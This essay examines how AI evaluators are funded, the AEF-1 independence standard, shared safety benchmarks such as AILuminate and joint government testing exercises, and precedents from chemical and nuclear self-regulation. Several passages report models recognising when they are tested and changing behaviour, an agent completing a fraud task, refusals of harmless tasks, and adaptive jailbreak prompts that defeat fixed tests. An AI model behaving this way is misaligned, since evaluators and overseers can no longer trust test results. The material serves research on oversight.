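Funders influence which questions evaluators answer, even when they don't ask for a particular result. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for tests of AI agents. The British and American government institutes then used several of the tests it had funded to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so one private funder affected what two governments measured. Its later call for proposals included abilities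 that could contribute to a global catastrophe. A researcher worried about invented sentences in hospital notes would probably have to find other funding, as did the academics who tested OpenAI's transcription model Whisper.

Some evaluators also depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and builds tests of models' abilities, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone (*Funders*). It would have trouble replacing a grant of that size if the donor's interests changed.

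Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about conflicts of interest in science and AI, objects to the donors' other interests. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the connections around the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations that published the open letter on embedded evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help to create evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight had worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity with similar ties to oil paid for the inspectors of BP and Shell.

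Bak-Coleman shows that the connections are close but gives no example of a donor changing a finding. METR's November review, which challenged Anthropic's account of its own progress, is some evidence against a general bias towards developers. But his argument is mainly about whether the public can trust the arrangement, and he can cite METR's own rule to support it. METR tells its staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less.

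### Gifts from developers' employees

Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal wealth, and the companies themselves gave nothing. The share from people with ties to developers may be higher, because Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave and leaves out former employees.

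Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, after a year in which nearly a third of its revenue came from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Employees who own Anthropic shares could gain if Transluce embarrassed OpenAI and lose if it embarrassed Anthropic. The donors may well want Anthropic scrutinized anyway, since employees who give to an outside evaluator are probably among those who most want their employers watched. But Transluce would find it hard to replace that revenue quickly, so it has a reason to care what these donors think of its work.

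METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including donations they direct others to make. Barnes had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR can afford the stricter rule because it has $71 million in commitments, but a new evaluator, whose most likely supporters work in the industry, may not be able to.

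### Fees and free computing

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the Faculty staff who will test its safeguards. It said it did this because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term, "we think funding should come from pooled or government sources". Accenture also has an agreement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. If Accenture offended Anthropic, it would risk losing that business as well as the evaluation fee.

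In the earlier weakest-link example, the developer's payment made the evaluator work harder because the amount depended on effort. A real developer can tell whether it likes a report much more easily than it can measure the effort behind it, and it can decline to renew the contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government licensing of evaluators, fears that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue will start "rubber-stamping" the developers' work.

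Developers can also pay outside organisations to build tests rather than to judge the developers' models. Anthropic offered such funding in 2024, as The Stack reported in *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. It was not immediately clear how the rest of the industry would share the results. This kind of funding can produce useful tests without making anyone judge the company that paid, although the company still chooses which proposals to support.

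Many evaluators that refuse cash accept free computing. METR has received free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models, and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In one report it disclosed that this free use and its work on non-public models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) takes no cash from frontier developers or their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Asked whether DeepMind had paid for an audit, AVERI's Miles Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation for it.

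These computing credits are worth a modest amount. The $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face review equals about 3% of METR's 2024 contributions. With its current donors, METR could buy that much computing on public models. It could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused, so developers have more influence through access than through credits.

### Investors and governments

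Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Investors can fund an evaluator's growth before it has enough customers, but they eventually expect a return, which steers the company towards tests that someone will buy. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen told Curi that many evaluations measure performance but not things such as how often a model writes software with security holes.

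An evaluator's investor may also compete with the company under test. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, it owns part of a firm whose researchers work inside its main rival. OpenAI evidently did not see that as a reason to exclude Goodfire.

METR also receives government money. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Governments don't sell frontier models, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But some own a stake in a developer, as Canada does in Cohere, and others may not want to pay for evaluation. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and a government that takes this view has little reason to fund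 an alternative to it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI usually compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties either to the results, according to Stan Ventures. The arrangements for the pilot that began in November differ between assessors.

| Assessor | What OpenAI provides | Other income or backing |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No money, under METR's general policy; access to models | Donations, a small European contract and free tokens from several developers |
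| Transluce | No money; computing, devices and temporary workspace | Donations, including those from developers' employees |
| Apollo Research | Access to models and data; unclear whether it receives a fee | Also offers a monitoring product, Watcher |
| Goodfire | Access to models' internal workings; unclear whether it receives a fee | Investors, including Anthropic in 2025 |

Donors are paying the METR and Transluce staff who check OpenAI's work, while OpenAI bears the cost of hosting them. Transluce listed its terms in its announcement. Goodfire seems more likely than Apollo to receive a fee, because OpenAI's researchers are the main users of its findings. A fee would be normal for that kind of work, but it would matter more for Apollo, which is supposed to report to the public on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company.

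These evaluators are much smaller than the companies they examine. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR's $71 million is about a third of 1% of $20 billion, the low end of that range. OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, at least 70 times METR's $71 million. The industry could easily pay for far more evaluation, but it would need a way to do so without choosing and dismissing the evaluators itself.

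### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. It includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each assessment.

AEF-1 has three main rules about money and conflicts of interest. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. It must disclose conflicts relevant to each evaluation, such as staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

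None of these rules forbids a fee. Transluce's policy, which it designed to be consistent with AEF-1, permits paid evaluations if both Transluce and the developer disclose the payment. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026. Its policy also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, directly or through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems. Transluce owns no shares in AI developers and accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control.

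The checklist can reveal problems that a developer would prefer not to publicize. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, but that it got four. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers can see from the disclosure how rushed the test was, but disclosing this did not get SecureBio more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

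### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1 as evidence of their safeguards. He read it and wrote *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). In it, he imagines an evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from a charity whose founder invested in that company. While he is assessing his old employer, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

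His most convincing objection concerns time. AEF-1 asks only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a competitor "simultaneously", so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He gives three examples:

- One member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November assessment, and the checklist answer about simultaneous employment was still "No".
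- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and his recent job does not appear in the report's checklist.

Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist question asked for. That supports his point about the question, but not a charge that METR hid the conflict.

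He also notes that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under test but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking that rule. The evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding, as Goodfire would if Anthropic still holds shares in it. American heart associations go further when they write medical guidelines. Panel members with ties to a rival drug maker may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

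AEF-1 covers shares owned by a spouse or dependant, but Bak-Coleman thinks it is too lenient about other relatives, friends and colleagues. Donors' stakes in AI companies can also go undisclosed. METR volunteered in one report that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

METR had faced questions about such ties before. Curi reported in September that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to evaluate its models. Robin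 Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, similarly told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

Bloomfield's argument is a good reason not to ban everyone who has worked in the industry, but it doesn't explain why a checklist should omit that work, since a question about the previous four years would take almost no effort. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company has its own protocol on conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods for the four assessors, so waiting periods are evidently practical. It would be better for evaluators to adopt their own protocol than to rely on the company they are assessing.

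After the Hugging Face review, researchers from METR and Redwood admitted worrying about whether they would be invited back. No disclosure rule can remove that worry, because the developer would still decide which evaluators return. Someone else would have to make that decision.

### Paying in common

The best evidence on whether paying evaluators from a shared pool would help comes from pollution control. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others re-check some of the readings. These auditors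 reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the effect of the pooled fee alone is unknown.

AI companies already have a small common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The founders intended it for research grants, such as work on new ways to test models, and not for checking whether the sponsors keep their promises. METR has since raised about seven times as much in six months.

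Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a larger version, a common AI Assessment Fund. The Forum would bring together its founding members and provide the initial funding. The plan's premise is that philanthropy has been too unpredictable and small to support evaluators at scale. Brundage has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding.

If developers paid evaluators through a shared fund, no single company could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. Suppose the six companies that signed the White House Accord each had 20 outside evaluators, at $500,000 a year per person including computing. That would total $60 million a year, or $10 million per company. But companies could free-ride on a voluntary fund, because a better supply of trained evaluators and tested methods would help even those that didn't contribute. The companies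 would also have to stay out of the fund's decisions, or a board of six developers could refuse to hire an evaluator that had embarrassed one of them.

A compulsory levy would deal with the free-riding. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year, the $10 million in this example is 0.1%, which is too little to slow anyone down. Legislators would have to define who owes the levy and what to base it on. A flat fee would weigh most on small developers, while one based on spending would give companies a reason to understate it. Financial auditing offers a precedent. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to oversee auditors and funded it with annual fees on listed companies, scaled to their size. The fees paid for inspecting the auditors, but each company went on hiring and paying its own. An AI levy that followed this model would check the evaluators' work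 without ending their dependence on the developers.

Public funding would separate evaluators from developers most completely. At the same rate, taxpayers would pay $60 million a year, and they also benefit when a model does not break into a health insurer's computers. Making the public pay for checks on some of the world's richest companies might seem odd, but the greater difficulty is that a new government can cut the budget, so evaluators may soften what they write about the government's favoured companies. A levy that goes straight to an evaluation body, without an annual vote, would reduce that risk.

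American legislators have mostly taken up licensing. In June 2025 Fathom proposed a marketplace of independent verification organisations, which a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, made the idea a key provision of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill they introduced in July 2026. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two related bills, one setting up a framework for such organisations and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both, and OpenAI has also backed the verification provision in the federal bill.

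In a marketplace the developers would presumably choose and pay the verifiers, and Freedman fears that this would lead to rubber-stamping. He proposes government oversight, under which a verifier that approved everything could lose its licence. The state would pay for little beyond the staff to supervise verifiers, and the number of evaluators could grow with demand. But developers could still look for the most lenient licensed firm unless the regulator assigned the verifiers, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or checked enough of their work to catch the lenient ones.

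## Common safety tests and joint numerical targets

Even an evaluator with a secure income cannot judge whether several companies have met a safety target unless someone has set one. None of the five main AI pledges contains a joint target in the strict sense of a number that several organisations must reach together.

The 2023 White House commitments list activities such as red-teaming but set no performance level for models to reach, and neither do the later pledges. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some of the resulting frameworks contain no numerical thresholds. The pledges do set shared deadlines, but a company meets those by publishing a document or hiring an auditor, regardless of how its models behave.

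The American government has also acted without an agreed number. In June 2026 it reportedly told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, yet Hashim wrote in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that nobody had defined what makes a model safe to release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. A joint target needs a common test, a pass mark and a decision about who must reach it.

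An industry association and a network of government institutes have each built common tests, mainly with their members' own staff and computing.

### AILuminate

AILuminate tests whether a chatbot gives harmful replies to people who ask for them. MLCommons, a nonprofit association, built it in partnership with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean nonprofit. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) report in *AILuminate* that volunteers led eight teams, which anyone could join, and chose the hazards by consensus. Many contributors worked for companies such as Nvidia, Google, Meta and Intel, which presumably paid for their time. MLCommons hired three suppliers to write the prompts and two companies to label sample replies. Some developers helped pay for the project, and sponsors could have their own systems included in the first results.

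The test covers 12 hazards. Five are physical, such as violent crime and suicide, and five are non-physical, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings. For advice on health, law, money or voting, the judges check only whether the reply includes a disclaimer. A chatbot can therefore pass with wrong medical advice if it tells the user to see a doctor.

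The MLCommons benchmark has 24,000 English prompts, half for developers to practise on and half for the official test, with 1,000 per hazard in each half. Some imitate a user who asks directly for something harmful, and others a user who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who keeps adapting the attack. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them.

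Several language models judge the replies together, and people check a small sample. MLCommons keeps the exact combination of models secret too, because a developer could otherwise use it as a filter and get a perfect score without making its own model safer. The judges seldom pass a harmful reply, but they often fail harmless ones.

A system's grade depends mostly on how it compares with a reference. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. If that score were 2%, or 240 harmful replies to the 12,000 official prompts, the grades would work like this:

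| Grade | Rule | Harmful replies out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies, whatever the reference | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | More than half but less than 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than three times | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | Three times or more | 720 or more |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reports the first English results, which cover 15 systems. None earned Excellent, four earned Very Good, including two Claude models, and eight earned Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output. The only Poor went to OLMo, an older open model that MLCommons included to show how hard the test was.

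The French list names only three systems. MLCommons left out models from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia because the providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results. The AILuminate paper's first author worked at Nvidia, so a company can help build a common test and still keep a model out of the published results. The signers of a joint target would have to agree in advance which products it covers, or the weakest ones might never appear in the results.

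The relative grades are useful to buyers but awkward as targets because the reference can change. Suppose a chatbot scores 2% against a 2% reference and earns Good. If the best small models, which set the reference, then improve to 1%, the same chatbot drops to Fair without having changed. The 0.1% mark for Excellent is the closest thing in AILuminate to a fixed target, but MLCommons set it only as an ideal to encourage progress, and no group of companies has promised to reach it.

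The grades are also uncertain. The judges' mistakes were the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues observed, and one system's plausible scores can span more than one grade. Scoring the reference with the same judges cancels part of this error.

### The network of government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It adopted its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), after talks in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

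Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint testing exercises, meant more to improve testing methods than to rank models. In the first, in November 2024, they tested one model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results, according to the network.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led. The exercise covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts included 400 from AILuminate and others on privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated the prompts or checked machine translations, and each then judged the replies in one to three languages. Japan and Australia reran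 the tests in Japanese and Mandarin.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two strands. In one, agents faced tasks that could lead them to commit fraud or leak sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In the other, agents attempted hacking puzzles from two public collections, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79).

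| Institute | Documented testing of models | Other contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | All languages in the fraud and leakage strand | Led that strand, wrote the guide for human judges |
| United Kingdom | Hacking | Led that strand, supplied the statistical method |
| European Union | Hacking | |
| Australia | Hacking | Checked the English judgements |
| France | A variation with another model | Supplied tasks, tried a different prompt for the AI judge |
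| South Korea | Variations in randomness and model size | Checked the English judgements, helped to analyse the hacking results |
| Japan | None | Checked the English judgements |
| Kenya | None | Wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools, judged replies in Kiswahili, helped to analyse the hacking results |
| Canada | None | Helped to analyse the hacking results |

The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, although the hacking strand used a version of Cybench that its institute had built.

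Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied these roles and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from judging replies to writing tasks, but no published record shows it running a model, though the researchers do not conclude that it could not have. They are concerned that an institute can supply tasks and languages while others control the computing and the scoring rules. This tends to happen when each member contributes what it can afford, because running models costs more than judging a few hundred replies.

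### How language, settings and scoring changed the results

In the second exercise, human judges accepted 85.1% of one model's replies on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, generally within 10 to 15%. Results were weakest on jailbreaking, where judges accepted about 50% of replies from at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the models did better in some other languages than in English.

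A translated prompt can also change meaning, because a reply that counts as harmful in one country may be legal in another. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which judged the Cantonese replies, pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The AI judge disagreed with human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the AI judge accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. Judging agents was harder. The two AI judges in the third exercise disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

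The agents passed far fewer tests than the chatbots, with average pass rates of 46% and 23%. But Seah and colleagues also counted an agent as failing if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools, and about 30% of the harmless English tasks failed for technical reasons. The agents would therefore have looked safer if only harmful actions had counted as failures.

Some test settings affected results much more than others. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success at hacking but hardly affected the other's. Korea found that temperature had no significant effect on an agent's behaviour in the fraud and leakage tasks. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agents' tools did not significantly affect hacking, but the choice of puzzle collection had a large effect. Extra computing helped up to a point. On Intercode, one model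 solved over half the puzzles within 125,000 tokens per attempt, and both models' gains had mostly levelled off before a million. A tester with a very small computing budget would have stopped while success was still rising quickly and reported a less capable, apparently safer model. Poorly funded testing can therefore err in the developer's favour even if the tester is honest.

### One model on both sides of a limit

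Luck also affected results. For 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, one model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. Whether a model meets a target can depend on the scoring rule chosen for such puzzles.

Suppose several developers agree to add safeguards to any model that can solve at least 50 of 100 hacking puzzles. One model always solves 20 of them, never solves 40, and has a 30% chance of solving each of the other 40 on any given attempt. Tester A reports the average number solved per attempt, which is 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 32. Tester B counts a puzzle as solved if any of n attempts succeeds, so each uncertain puzzle has a 1 − 0.7ⁿ chance of being counted.

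| Attempts at each puzzle | Tester A's expected score | Tester B's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 32 | 46 |
| 5 | 32 | 53 |
| 10 | 32 | 59 |

With ten attempts each, the testers put the same model on opposite sides of the limit. Tester B would also disagree with a colleague who used the same rule but stopped after three attempts. The better rule depends on the danger. Someone attacking a stolen database offline can easily try again, so one success in ten attempts is enough. If the first failed attempt would set off an alarm, the average is more informative.

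The choice of judge can also change whether a model meets the target. Suppose developers promise at least 90% acceptable replies. Out of 1,000 replies, 870 are harmless, 50 are openly harmful and 80 give a warning followed by harmful details. A careful human judge accepts only the harmless replies, so the model scores 87% and fails. It would score 95% and pass with an AI judge that also accepts any reply with a warning.

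The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), deals with part of this problem. It recommends that testers always use the same scoring criteria and judges when comparing models. Prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities. The document covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out agents and attempts to break safeguards, which matter most for the dangers that led to the autumn 2026 pledges. Members planned to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

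### What a usable joint target needs

Holding several organisations to a shared target requires an agreed measure, a baseline, a date, a named owner for each part of the work and someone to pay for the testing. For example, a hypothetical limit of one faulty clinical note in ten thousand would need all five.

The measure must define what counts as an invented sentence and say who decides doubtful cases. It must also specify how testers choose the notes, because a sample of short, quiet consultations would make the model look more accurate than it is. The baseline is the error rate at the start, on the same kind of notes. Earlier counts, from short clips and public meetings, vary too widely to use as a baseline. Without one, nobody could tell whether a rate of one in ten thousand was a great improvement or the rate Nabla had already achieved. The deadline prevents the target from staying "in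 progress" indefinitely.

Naming who is responsible for each task makes a failure traceable. If Nabla were responsible for keeping the recordings and erased them, the academics could not confirm that the three had met the target, but everyone would know why.

Counting the faulty notes would be expensive. If one note in ten thousand were faulty, a random sample of 30,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none. The academics would therefore have to check about 30,000 notes and find no errors before they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below the limit. At ten minutes a note, that would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three years for one person. At $60 an hour it would cost $300,000, and a new version of the model would need a new count. Each party could reasonably hope that another would pay.

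AILuminate already measures harmful replies from chatbots, and MLCommons could set a baseline by keeping one version of the reference system fixed. Companies that wanted a joint target could then promise that by a certain date every flagship system would produce at most half as many harmful replies as that baseline. They would still have to name the products covered, decide who is responsible for a model that another firm has adapted, and pay MLCommons for regular tests.

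### The case against numbers

A company that has to reach a target score may raise its score without improving safety. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on AILuminate but be useless. Seah and colleagues prevented this in their agent tests by counting refusing a harmless task as a failure. Companies can also tune a model to a test. MLCommons forbids developers to make a system selectively refuse the tested topics or to advertise results for a version other than the one tested, and it can permanently ban those that do. But testing a model through its developer's own online service sends the secret prompts to that service, which Ghosh and colleagues list among the ways a benchmark can go wrong.

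Public bodies are trying to keep test questions out of training data. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a programme that tests models on hidden data with common scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. In October Scale AI published a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale's Max Fenkell said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported. However, outsiders cannot check whether hidden questions are any good.

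Hidden questions do not help if the model can tell it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report (2026) warned that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour. In the third joint exercise, agents showed awareness of being tested in at least seven of the English tasks, and one completed a fraudulent application while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the tested settings.

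Tests with fixed prompts also don't measure how well a model resists attackers who adapt. PRISM Eval, a testing company that contributed to AILuminate, automatically improved its attack prompts, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A company could meet a target on the fixed prompts while its model remained highly vulnerable to an attacker who keeps revising prompts.

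Safety tests also go out of date. The models on AILuminate's first English list date from 2024, and NAAIMES advises testers to check whether a test is "saturated", meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models. MLCommons replaces old versions and requires companies to label results from them as obsolete. This protects buyers, but a target tied to an old version would also have to change, and the companies might press for an easier target.

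These objections are weaker for common failures that people can count in ordinary use. For example, medical transcription software cannot perform better for a test if the testers choose which recordings to check after the appointments are over.

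## Joint pledges and targets in chemicals, nuclear power and public health

The first joint AI pledge dates from 2023, so nobody knows how well such pledges last over decades, but other fields have longer records. American nuclear utilities have jointly paid for inspections since 1979, American chemical companies launched a joint safety programme in 1989, and three British government departments adopted a shared target for child obesity in England in 2004.

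### Responsible Care

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's accident also hurt the reputation of more careful companies.

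In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. Its members, about 180 firms that produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices on subjects such as emergency planning, transport and waste.

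The codes specified which programmes companies should run but set no results for them to reach. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and left the amount to each company. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company also assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time of the study. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association took it partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

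King and Lenox could test the programme because a federal law covered both members and non-members. Since 1987, plants that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report what they release. King and Lenox matched these reports to staff numbers for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level.

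The firms most likely to join were large, well-known chemical specialists and firms that polluted more than others in the same branch. After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

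The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but this is weak evidence that the programme worked, because after 1989 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. They also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

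Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. The programme will look worse than it is if firms join because they are struggling to cut pollution, and better if they join because they were already cleaning up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using factors that affect whether a firm joins but have no direct effect on the plant under study. For example, if Dow Chemical faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the whole company becomes more likely to join, but the pressure does not directly change what Dow emits in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant still pollutes more or less than similar plants, membership is the more likely cause. They also used firms' membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed as one of these factors.

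Their data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent non-member plants. Pollution fell by about 4% a year across all the plants, so joining set a plant back by roughly four years. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version with fewer plants, found no average difference in pollution per employee, and increases of 7–9% only in some versions of the model. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

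The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found an improvement among members. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own staff, while legal emissions mostly harm other people, so companies had more reason to follow the safety codes than the pollution code.

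From 2005 the association required every member to get independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. This makes it harder for a company to claim credit for work it hasn't done. The pollution estimates end in 2001, so they do not show whether certification helped. A certifier can check that a company follows the codes, but certification won't make a company's pollution goal ambitious if the company still picks the goal itself.

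### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up a body to raise its own standards, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Its first annual budget was $11 million, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*. INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with one of its executives.

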